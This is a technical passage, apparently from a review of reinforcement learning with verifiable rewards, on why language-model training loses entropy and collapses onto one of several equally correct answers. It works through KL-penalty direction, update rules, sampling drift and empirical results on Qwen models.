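*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) defines a model's "empirical support" as the set of correct answers whose probability exceeds some small number ε. This threshold is a more useful test than whether an answer is possible at all, because a penalty can keep every correct answer possible while leaving most of them too unlikely for a user to notice.

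The target formula also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare correct answer. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, every correct answer's probability grows by the same factor, which is at most 1 divided by the reference model's probability of being right. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and produces an unusual correct solution once in a million attempts, the target produces that solution at most once in 100,000 attempts.

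### Is reverse KL to blame?

Many researchers attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence between the policy π and the target G in the objective. Reverse KL, written KL(π‖G), averages over the policy's outputs, so the penalty is small when the policy leaves out something the target includes. Forward KL, written KL(G‖π), averages over the target's outcomes and grows without limit as the policy's probability for any one of them approaches zero.

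The usual example has a target distribution with two separate peaks and a policy that can only be a single bell curve. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both peaks and the gap between them. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) applies this account to RLVR and recommends other divergences. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) makes the case in more detail. It treats ordinary policy-gradient training as the limit in which the entropy bonus shrinks to zero, and argues that the target then puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response and reverse KL keeps the policy there. The argument holds if one response is strictly best. But if several responses tie for the highest reward, exp(r/α) is the same for all of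 them at every α, so the limiting target gives them equal probability. The argument therefore doesn't explain collapse among equally correct answers, which is the usual situation in RLVR.

GX-Chen and colleagues object that the two-peak picture depends on a policy too simple to match the target. If the policy can match the target, both divergences reach zero there. They fitted a flexible distribution to a two-peaked target, and it recovered both peaks whichever divergence they minimized.

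They also point out that people often mix up two different uses of forward KL. Replacing the usual penalty with KL(ref‖π) measures how far the policy is from the *reference model*. It doesn't make training minimize forward KL towards a good target. In fact, the gradient of the new objective isn't, in general, the gradient of a forward KL towards any fixed distribution. Its best policy, when the highest-reward outcomes are among those the reference can produce, is

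G(y) = β ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two outcomes with equal rewards, Λ − r(y) is the same, so the odds are again those of the reference model.

When rewards are unequal, the forward penalty favors the higher-reward outcome less strongly than their summary suggests. If the reference policy gives two outcomes equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the forward penalty produces odds for the better outcome of 2.4 to 1 at β = 0.1, 20 to 1 at β = 0.01 and 200 to 1 at β = 0.001. The reverse penalty's odds at β = 0.001 are about 10⁴³ to 1. Neither penalty keeps the two outcomes in similar proportions at that setting, but a service handling many requests would still see the weaker outcome regularly under the forward penalty and almost never under the reverse one.

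Minimizing forward KL towards the target amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from it, but those samples are hard to draw. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* likewise matches supervised fine-tuning with forward KL, and KL-penalized reinforcement learning with reverse KL.

Li, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by working within each group of sampled answers. They give each answer a share that grows exponentially with its reward, and train the policy's relative preferences to match those shares. Their method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality for hard combinatorial problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

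They also claim that a perfect match would make the policy sample answers in proportion to their exponentiated rewards. But the method compares average log-probabilities *per token*, and small differences in the average add up over a long answer. Suppose two answers of 1,000 tokens have averages of −0.010 and −0.020. The method rates them as almost even, at 50.2% to 49.8%, although the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write the first. The method may help with exploration, but its proof doesn't guarantee a mixture of answers.

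### When the policy can't match the target

The direction of KL matters when the policy can't represent the target, and Dymetman studies this case. He considers rewards of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, his term for the base model with its incorrect outputs removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Of all the policies that are always correct, the filtered model has the smallest KL(π‖ref), so in principle a weak KL penalty selects a varied policy.

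His smallest example has five outcomes, of which the first three are correct. The base model gives them probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The filtered model gives the three correct ones 20%, 44% and 36%. A policy that always picks the first outcome is just as correct, but its KL divergence from the base model is larger, at 2.30 nats compared with 0.69. The objective multiplies that difference by β, so complete collapse lowers the objective by only 0.016 at β = 0.01 and by 0.0016 at β = 0.001.

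Suppose the filtered model isn't available and the choice is between two imperfect policies. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the filtered model's proportions among the correct outcomes. The second is right 98% of the time but gives the third outcome 88% of the probability and the other two correct outcomes 5% each. The first policy is much closer to the filtered model, but the second scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, because its five extra percentage points of correctness outweigh its larger penalty.

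Dymetman argues that language models often face this kind of choice. To write one correct text every time, a model only has to make each token of that text very likely. To match the filtered model, it has to adjust its probabilities wherever texts branch, according to how likely each branch is to end in a correct answer. For some base models and simple checks, no model of the same type can match the filtered model exactly. A small β then favours policies that concentrate on a few reliable outputs.

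The right β also depends on the base model. For a target that is correct 90% of the time, β should be 0.23 if the base model is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is correct half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose the percentage of correct outputs they want and calculate β from it.

A test of the argument used sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last symbols match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chose the last symbol based only on the middle one, without access to the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a policy can produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%. At β = 0.01, it had 99.6%, and the entropy was 0.04 nats, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. Eight random base models showed the same general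 pattern.

The policy's poor memory explains only part of this collapse. A policy that always starts and ends with 0 and varies the middle symbol is always correct without remembering the first symbol. Its KL penalty is also smaller than that of a policy that always writes 000. For example, if the base model gives 000, 010 and 020 a probability of 4% each, the penalties are 2.1 and 3.2 nats respectively. Poor memory can therefore explain the drop from nine correct sequences to three, but the drop from three to one happened because training failed to find a better policy that the model could represent.

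Dymetman reports a related failure with a full-memory policy, which could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the base model still collapsed when β was small. Early on, the strong pull towards correctness moved the policy close to a single output before it could spread out. The collapse was much milder when he started from a policy already trained with a moderate β.

He favours replacing reverse KL with forward KL towards the filtered model, or with a measure between the two. In his own test, the forward-KL policy with the limited memory kept its variety but was correct only 39% of the time, barely above the base model's 35%. Lee and colleagues say that, similarly, switching the penalty to forward KL in language models moves probability to responses that earn no reward, while removing the penalty leads models to exploit flaws in the reward. They keep reverse KL and change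 the reference distribution instead.

Dymetman's argument about limited policies is plausible for a mixture of varied solutions to a hard maths problem, where the model can't predict which lines of reasoning will succeed. It is much less plausible for a 70/30 choice between two words, which a language model can represent in a single next-token distribution.

GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave it a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They tried a range of values for β, the weight of the KL penalty, and both directions of the penalty. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty collapsed to a single answer, while many runs with their modified reward, MARA, kept picking the two numbers about equally often.

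Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. But when two answers are equally rewarded, the target keeps the base model's odds between them. If the base model had favoured 1 by 4 to 1, the best policy would still have answered 2 a fifth of the time. A run that settles on 2 has moved against the base model's preference. Neither the target distribution nor a policy too limited to represent it can explain that, so the cause has to be in how training moves the policy.

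## Why does training drift towards one of several equally good outcomes?

Training can settle on one of several equally good outcomes for two reasons. While the policy still makes mistakes, training may reinforce its most common good outcome faster than the others. Training also uses a limited sample of answers, so it can reinforce one outcome more than the others by chance. The strength of both effects depends on the update rule, and in some cases they disappear.

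### The leader's advantage

Suppose each outcome i has its own logit z(i), and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward J, as if it could average over infinitely many samples. The gradient with respect to z(i) is p(i)a(i), where a(i) = r(i) − J is the advantage. If the steps are very small, the logits move almost continuously:

dz(i)/dt = p(i) a(i)

Here t is the learning rate times the number of updates. For a softmax policy, log( p(i)/p(j) ) equals z(i) − z(j), so

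d/dt log( p(i)/p(j) ) = p(i) a(i) − p(j) a(j)

The probabilities appear on the right because the policy samples likely outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves this equation and concludes that collapse is inevitable and exponentially fast, even when rewards are equal. It attributes the collapse to a feedback loop in which a slightly more likely outcome gets a larger update, which makes the outcome more likely still and its next update even larger.

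The equation is correct, but it doesn't imply the conclusion. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratios between their probabilities never change. Under exact gradients, a policy that splits its choices 70/30 between two such outcomes stays at 70/30 however long it trains.

The more probable of two equally good outcomes gains on the other only if the policy sometimes produces a worse one. For example, if three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 1 and 0, the expected reward is 0.8, so each of the two good outcomes has an advantage of 0.2. The log of the ratio of the first outcome's probability to the second's initially grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04.

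### How fast the leader pulls away

The paper doesn't follow such a case over time, but its own equation is enough to do so. The advantage of each right answer equals p(3), the probability of the wrong one, which gives

dz(1)/dt = p(1) p(3)

dz(2)/dt = p(2) p(3)

dz(3)/dt = −(1 − p(3)) p(3)

Two quantities stay constant. One is the sum of the three logits, because the three rates add up to zero. The other is

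C = exp(−z(2)) − exp(−z(1))

because both exponentials shrink at the same rate, p(3) divided by the softmax denominator. The ratio of the right answers can be written in terms of C:

p(1)/p(2) = 1 + C exp(z(1))

As z(1) grows, exp(−z(1)) approaches zero, so z(2) levels off at −log C. The sum of the logits is fixed, so z(3) then falls as fast as z(1) rises, and p(3) shrinks in proportion to exp(−2z(1)). dz(1)/dt is therefore also proportional to exp(−2z(1)), which means that exp(z(1)), and with it the ratio, grows like the square root of t.

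When the probabilities of the two correct answers start at 0.5 and 0.3, their ratio reaches 10 to 1 at t ≈ 640, 100 to 1 at t ≈ 70,000 and 1,000 to 1 at t ≈ 7 million. If the log-ratio had kept growing at its initial rate, the ratio would have reached 100 to 1 by t ≈ 100. The ratio grows even more slowly when the two probabilities start closer together. If they start at 0.41 and 0.39, with the wrong answer still at 0.2, the ratio doesn't reach 2 to 1 until t ≈ 7,800.

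The feedback loop weakens as training removes the wrong answer, because the average reward rises towards the reward for a right answer. The advantage of both right answers shrinks, and so do the updates that push their probabilities apart. The policy still collapses onto one right answer in the limit, but most of the collapse happens long after the policy has stopped making mistakes in practice. When one right answer is 10 times as likely as the other, the wrong answer's probability is already below 0.1%.

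The paper also says its equation holds regardless of entropy bonuses or KL penalties, as long as the objective remains expected return. But adding either term changes the objective. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that, with exact gradients, softmax policy gradient with an entropy bonus converges exponentially fast to the best policy for the regularized objective. That policy gives tied outcomes equal probabilities.

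An experiment in the same paper shows this kind of collapse. An agent moved across a grid towards two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both endpoints early on, but by the end of training nearly all of its runs ended at the one with 35 paths. If the bonus had been the only influence and had counted every path equally, the split would have been 5 to 1. Something else must have pushed the policy further towards that endpoint, but the experiment can't distinguish the advantage of already being ahead from luck in sampling.

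### Different update rules give different answers

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, and ordinary policy gradient by how much the parameters change. For a softmax policy with one logit per outcome, this removes the factor p(i):

dz(i)/dt = a(i)

The log-ratio then changes at the rate a(i) − a(j), which equals r(i) − r(j), so equally rewarded outcomes keep their ratio even while the policy makes mistakes. In the three-outcome example, the wrong answer disappears and the right ones end at 62.5% and 37.5%, still in the ratio 5 to 3.

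When the rewards differ, the natural gradient makes the ratio grow exponentially. The abstract of *Expected Return* describes this case, with the log-ratio evolving linearly in the reward difference, but the theorem in the body describes the plain gradient. Neither gradient causes exponential collapse between tied outcomes.

The choice of rule also explains an apparent disagreement between two theoretical papers about GRPO. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain gradient and finds that the correct answer with the highest initial probability always ends up with all the probability. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the natural gradient and finds that correct answers keep their relative probabilities. According to a footnote in *Rate or Fate?*, correct answers in its model also keep their relative probabilities under the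 natural gradient.

Rad and colleagues split the policy into its total probability of being wrong, p, and the shares y(i) of the correct answers among themselves. With a perfect checker and learning rate η, the shares follow

dy(i)/dt = η √(p(1 − p)) · y(i) ( y(i) − Σ y(j)² )

A correct answer gains if its share is above Σ y(j)² and loses if it is below. For shares of 62.5% and 37.5%, that threshold is 53%. The square root in front slows the process as mistakes become rare. By contrast, training pushes hardest against the most common wrong answers, so their shares even out as their total shrinks.

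GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns the plain gradient's factor of p(1 − p) into its square root. The standard deviation is small when nearly every answer is right, so the division magnifies the few remaining updates and the leading answer gains on the others faster. The theorem by Rad and colleagues implies that the ratio grows in proportion to t with a single wrong answer and can approach t² with many. For the plain gradient, the same theorem gives the square-root growth derived above.

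The next table shows how the ratio between the leading outcome and the runner-up grows in the long run under each rule, assuming exact gradients and one logit per outcome.

| Update rule | All outcomes tied | Two tied outcomes and one wrong one | Two outcomes with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | constant | like √t | like t |
| Policy gradient with GRPO's scaling | constant | like t | like t² |
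| Natural policy gradient | constant | constant | exponentially |

When outcomes are nearly tied, GRPO's scaling can also make a negligible difference in reward push the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong answers. Suppose a group contains four answers that score 1.00 and four that score 0.99. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0.

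Language models don't follow any row of the table exactly. They share weights across prompts and tokens, so an update to one answer also changes others, and their optimizers rescale each weight's gradient. Mei and colleagues note that researchers often interpret PPO, the method on which GRPO builds, as a form of natural gradient. Rad and colleagues tested their prediction about accuracy by using deliberately faulty rewards to train Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python, but they didn't measure the shares of different correct solutions. It therefore remains uncertain how strong the leader's advantage is in a real language model.

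### Luck in sampling

Training estimates its gradients from a handful of answers. This adds noise even when the exact gradient is zero.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies how REINFORCE updates M interchangeable tokens that earn the same reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, multiplies each sampled action's gradient by its reward. After one sample, the chosen token's logit rises by η(1 − 1/M) relative to the group's average, and each of the others falls by η/M, apart from a factor that depends on the input. If the tokens start out equally likely, these changes average to zero over all possible samples, but any single update makes the sampled token more likely than the others. With two tokens and η = 0.1, one update turns an even split into 52.5/47.5. If the policy also makes mistakes, the leading token's advantage can then widen this random gap.

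Each new sample comes from the already shifted policy, so the changes accumulate and the split takes a random walk. At 90/10, sampling the likely answer widens the gap between the logits by 0.02, and sampling the rare answer narrows it by 0.18. The likely answer comes up nine times as often, so the two effects balance on average, and the policy has no tendency to return to where it started.

With the natural gradient, small learning rates and no correction for the average reward, a single rewarded sample changes the probabilities in an especially simple way:

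new p(i) = (1 − η) p(i) + η if training sampled outcome i

new p(i) = (1 − η) p(i) otherwise

A population changes in the same way when copies of one randomly chosen member replace a fraction η of it. Geneticists call this random walk neutral drift. A gene variant spreads or dies out by chance, although it makes no difference to survival. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) explains the standard Wright–Fisher model of this process in a study of how words spread through text that models write and then learn from. A variant's expected share stays constant, but the fluctuations accumulate until one variant takes over. Each variant's probability of taking over equals its current share.

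Starting from a trained 70/30 mixture of A and B, about 70% of training runs would therefore end with a policy that always picks A, and about 30% with one that always picks B. The average over many runs would still be about 70/30, so the collapse would be visible only in individual runs.

Neutral drift could also explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the answer that was less likely under the base model. The leader's advantage alone favours the answer that starts out more likely, but neutral drift sometimes makes the other answer dominant.

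How long the drift takes depends on the noise in the updates. If each update moves an even split by about one percentage point in a random direction, the standard formula for neutral drift predicts that one outcome will take over after about 3,500 updates on average. Halving the size of the moves quadruples that time. If each update averages over B independent answers, the moves shrink by a factor of √B and the expected time grows by a factor of B.

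Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derived the same kind of random walk for GRPO and simulated it with twelve possible solutions, eight of which were correct and belonged to three strategies. They counted a run as collapsed once a single solution had at least 75% of the probability and its strategy had at least 90%. With batches of 16 answers, the median run collapsed after about 4,700 updates. With batches of 64, no run collapsed within 5,000 updates. This fits the prediction that larger batches slow the drift, although it comes from only five runs per setting and a policy far simpler than a language model.

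### When every answer gets the same score

GRPO makes no update when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is zero. Without special handling, the formula would give 0/0, so implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or, as in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), set the advantage to zero directly.

Suppose a policy chooses between two right answers 70/30 and never makes a mistake. Every sample earns the same reward, so subtracting the mean leaves zero and the prompt produces no update, whichever answers are sampled. The random walk then stops, and the more likely answer no longer benefits from its lead. REINFORCE without the mean subtracted would still reinforce whatever it sampled.

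A group produces an update again when it contains a mistake. If the policy fails 1% of the time, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one failure. In a group with one failure, each right answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. If five of the right answers are A and two are B, the group reinforces A two and a half times as often as B. Drift therefore depends on how long the policy keeps failing. If the policy soon learns to answer a prompt reliably, it may keep much of its original mixture of answers to that prompt.

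When all of a prompt's sampled answers get the same score, they produce no gradient, but updates on other prompts change the same weights and can still shift the mix of answers. Developers may leave out such prompts, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in their experiments for *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. This removes no gradient, but it concentrates training on prompts where the policy still sometimes fails, which are the ones where the probabilities of different right answers can drift apart.

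The protection also fails if the reward depends on an answer's popularity. *Collective Dynamics* studies training without an answer key, where an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority of its group. With REINFORCE and groups of three, the average drift towards the more popular answer comes entirely from unanimous groups. Unanimous groups have no effect under GRPO, but training still drifts the same way because the more popular answer is more often the majority in groups that split two to one.

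### Premature commitment

Sampling noise can even make a policy settle on a worse outcome. Researchers have studied this in bandits, tasks in which the policy makes a single choice and receives a reward.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that the outcome can depend on the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward. In GRPO, the baseline is the group's mean reward. When a reward is above the baseline, the update makes the sampled action more likely. If the baseline is too low, even bad actions become more likely when sampled, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour "committal".

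One experiment used the natural gradient, a baseline of −1 and two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. Over 100 runs of 200 steps, the policy settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% or 22% of runs, with more failures at larger learning rates.

Another test used three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the best action started with a probability of about 0.6%. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, one above the baseline with the least noise and the other the same distance below it, so their updates were equally noisy. Some runs with the lower baseline got stuck on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action. Since the noise was equal, the difference came from whether drawing a worse action by chance makes that action more likely to be drawn again.

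Mei and colleagues measure this tendency with the "committal rate", which describes how fast the combined probability of all other actions would fall if training sampled the same action forever. The rate is the largest α for which that probability falls at least as fast as 1/t^α.

Whether the policy ever tries another action depends on how fast the chance of trying one shrinks. If that chance is 1/2 on the first step, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of never trying another action in n steps is 1/(n + 1). This approaches zero, so the policy will eventually try something else. If the chance instead halves each step, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, there is a 29% chance that the policy never tries another action.

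The plain softmax gradient behaves like the first example and still converges in probability to the best action when updates are sampled. The natural gradient without a baseline behaves like the second, and Mei and colleagues prove that it has a positive probability of settling permanently on any of the available actions. This reverses the ranking of the two methods under exact gradients, where the natural gradient reaches the best action much faster. Mei and colleagues also prove that any method without outside information about which action is best either finds it with certainty, at a rate no faster than 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes fails.

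These theorems assume a single best action and rewards without noise, so they don't directly cover ties. But if sampling luck can lock a policy into an action with a lower reward, it can presumably also lock it into one with an equal reward. Under the plain gradient, a policy with tied outcomes would never settle permanently on one. It would still spend most of its time choosing one of them almost every time, because updates become small or rare when the policy is nearly deterministic.

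A good baseline helps both when one action is best and when all outcomes are tied. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's current expected reward as the baseline can restore convergence to the best action under the sampled natural gradient. It attributes this mainly to less committal updates, and less to reduced noise. When all outcomes are tied, every reward equals the expected reward, so this baseline removes the updates altogether.

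### The covariance rule for entropy

The same quantities determine whether a single update raises or lowers the policy's entropy. If each logit changes by a small amount Δz(i), the entropy changes by

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(i) ( log p(i) + H ) Δz(i)

The average of log p(i) under the policy is −H, so the sum is a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together:

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log p, Δz )

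Entropy falls when training raises the logits of actions that are already likely. Cui and colleagues substitute the policy-gradient update, Δz(i) = η p(i) a(i), which gives

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log p, p·a )

For the natural gradient, the second term in the covariance is just a.

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the likely action earns 1 while the rare one earns 0. The advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, so the products p·a are +0.09 and −0.09. The covariance is

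0.9 × 0.1 × log 9 × 0.18 ≈ 0.036

With η = 0.1, one exact update lowers the entropy by about 0.0036 nats. The starting entropy is 0.33 nats.

If the rare action earns 1 and the likely one 0, the products change sign and the same update raises the entropy by 0.0036 nats. As training continues, the better action becomes more likely, and entropy rises to its maximum of 0.69 nats when the two actions are equally likely. After that, the better action is also the likelier one, so the covariance is positive and further training lowers entropy towards zero.

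Entropy can fall without tied outcomes collapsing into one. In the three-outcome example, the exact natural gradient lowers entropy from 1.03 to 0.66 nats entirely by removing the wrong answer, while the probabilities of the two right answers stay in a ratio of 5 to 3.

Cui and colleagues checked the rule while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as one action and averaging over many prompts. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, and the covariance stayed positive, as it must if entropy keeps falling. It was larger on easier prompts, where the model more often already preferred correct answers.

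The covariance rule is much less accurate for individual tokens than for the overall trend in entropy. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared its predictions with the actual change in entropy at each token position in three Qwen models and found correlations between about 0 and 0.05. They attribute this to the rule's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which also accounts for clipping (a limit on how far one update can move a token's probability), reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.42.

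Under their formula, a token counts as "likely" if its probability is above exp(−H), where H is the entropy at its position. At an entropy of 0.69 nats, that threshold is 50%. Reinforcing a likely token lowers the entropy, and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Penalizing a likely token instead spreads the probabilities out, while penalizing an unlikely one concentrates them further. Models mostly sample likely tokens, so rewards for right answers mainly lower entropy and penalties for wrong ones mainly raise it. Hao and colleagues confirmed this by training on each kind of answer separately. Entropy collapsed quickly with only correct answers and stayed high with only incorrect ones.

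## How fast does entropy fall when language models are trained on checkable tasks?

Most of the fall in entropy comes early in training. Cui and colleagues used RLVR to train 11 base models, which had only learned to predict text, on maths and programming problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The training used no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in token entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

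The fall in entropy also slows down a lot. If every 200 steps had completed 73% of the remaining fall, only 0.5% of it would have been left after step 800, but 6% was. This fits the theory in the previous section, in which updates shrink as mistakes become rare.

Token entropy ends up close to zero, but final answers can still vary. In one run in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, the token entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from about 0.37 nats to 0.018. Over a 1,000-token response, 0.018 nats per token adds up to about 26 bits, enough to allow many different outcomes. The trained model answered each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, 64 times. It was right 31% of the time but solved 63% of the problems at least once. These two figures would be equal if it had always given the same final answer to a problem.

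That comparison only shows variation between right and wrong answers. Each AIME problem has a single correct answer, so the comparison can't show whether a model would keep varying between two correct ones.

### A formula linking entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula described the relationship between entropy and accuracy during training:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. It is 1 when one token has all the probability at every step, and 1.65 at an entropy of 0.5 nats. According to the formula, accuracy rises linearly as exp(H) falls towards 1.

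If a is 0.3 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 21% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 37% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero. This 40%, which equals b − a, is the highest accuracy the model can reach by lowering its entropy. A model whose entropy has already fallen to 0.1 nats can gain only three more percentage points this way.

With two constants, the formula fitted curves of more than 200 points. Cui and colleagues also fitted it to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. Such predictions are useful for deciding whether to continue a run, but they are less impressive than they sound, because the formula was probably predicting only the last part of the fall in entropy. The 36 steps were 15% of the run, and the average model had lost 73% of its entropy within the first 8%.

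Three methods of estimating advantages gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that a and b depend little on the method. But a and b did change with the training data. The predicted ceiling therefore depends on both the model and the data, and better data could raise it.

Cui and colleagues studied the effect of model size by comparing five Qwen2.5 models. Both constants varied roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. They expected larger models to gain more accuracy for the entropy they lose and to reach higher ceilings. They also proposed using small models to predict how well a larger one would do after training. Five models from one family are weak evidence for predictions far outside their range of sizes. Comparing families is harder still, because the researchers matched the difficulty of the problems to each family's starting ability.

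### Does a model have to lose entropy to become more accurate?

Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trading entropy for reward. The fit alone doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Suppose entropy falls towards zero and accuracy rises towards a limit at the same rate:

H(t) = H(0) · exp(−t/T)

R(t) = R(∞) − (R(∞) − R(0)) · exp(−t/T)

Eliminating time gives

R = R(∞) − (R(∞) − R(0)) · H/H(0)

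This is a straight line, even though neither equation makes accuracy depend on entropy. At low entropy, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so Cui and colleagues' formula is also nearly a straight line. Any process that improved accuracy and reduced entropy on similar schedules would fit the formula well.

A better test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still improves. *Revisiting Entropy* did this by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. The model kept most of its entropy, finishing at 0.31 nats, compared with 0.018 for the same training without the bonus. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was about the same, at 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0% without it.

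Their other experiments support the same conclusion. Across the training variants they tried on the full set of problems, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a factor of about 60, but average maths accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 45.7%. The relationship between entropy and performance also depended on the task. During training on maths, lower entropy went with better programming (a rank correlation of −0.89) but worse instruction-following (+0.63).

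Cui and colleagues' formula only covers training without such interventions, so these results don't contradict it. But they are evidence against the idea that a model must use up its entropy to improve. Cui and colleagues doubt that the formula is universal, since other researchers have seen different entropy patterns with other models or with training data from other sources.

Losing entropy worsens calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct responses clearly higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. Training raised both sets of probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, and the effect was stronger in runs where entropy fell further.

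Responses also became more alike in wording. An earlier version of *Revisiting Entropy* measured how many different word sequences the responses contained and found that this had an average correlation of 0.87 with entropy during training. The measure doesn't show whether the responses reached different outcomes.

### What makes entropy fall faster

*Revisiting Entropy* identifies four factors that affect how fast entropy falls: the number of updates the model makes on each batch, the clipping limits, the variety of the training data, and the balance between positive and negative advantages. Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on maths, with a check on a Llama model. The table shows results for three of these factors. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five maths benchmarks.

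| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 4 updates, looser upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 4 updates, looser lower clipping limit | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 4 updates, tighter lower clipping limit | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
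| 4 updates, no clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| 4 updates, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| 4 updates, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

**Updates per batch.** Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often split each batch into parts and update the model once on each part. The later updates are "off-policy" because they use responses generated before the first update, by a slightly outdated policy. Going from one update per batch to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. It also raised the average reward on training problems by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy on the maths benchmarks rose by less than one percentage point.

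The run with four updates per batch also made four times as many updates in total, so the experiment doesn't show that outdated responses caused the faster fall in entropy. With the looser upper clipping limit, entropy rose during training, and extra updates made it rise faster. Extra updates therefore seem to speed up whatever change the other settings produce.

With the usual setting of 0.2, clipping stops a batch from raising a token's probability much above 1.2 times its value when the model generated the batch, or lowering it much below 0.8 times that value. The upper limit holds back unlikely tokens that turned out well, because a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before clipping blocks further increases. It doesn't restrict very likely tokens, such as one at 90%, whose limit would be 108%.

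Raising the upper clipping setting from 0.2 to 0.28 increased entropy. Raising the lower setting to 0.28 had the opposite effect, because it let training push unlikely tokens down further. Entropy was higher with both limits removed than with the usual settings, so ordinary clipping contributes to the fall. But clipping can't be the only cause, because entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.118 with one update per batch. In that case, the policy hasn't changed since it generated the responses, so clipping never applies.

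Training only on tokens with positive or zero advantages produced the lowest entropy in the table, and training only on those with negative or zero advantages produced the highest. This agrees with Hao and colleagues' experiments on correct and incorrect answers. In another run, ignoring a small random selection of the tokens with positive advantages slowed the fall in entropy, which ended at 0.058 instead of 0.018.

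**Training data.** The researchers also trained on subsets of their roughly 17,000 problems, with one update per batch. They chose some subsets at random and built others from clusters of similar problems. Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set, about 0.09 with 1,246 problems and between 0.02 and 0.03 with 616. The clustered subset gave slightly lower entropy than the random one at most sizes, but slightly higher entropy at 5,031 problems.

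*Revisiting Entropy* attributes these results to the variety of the data, but repetition could explain much of the effect of dataset size. With 256 problems in a batch, a model goes through 616 problems in two or three batches and 17,000 in about 66, so it sees each problem in the small set far more often. Comparing the clustered and random subsets is a fairer test of variety, and the differences between them were small.

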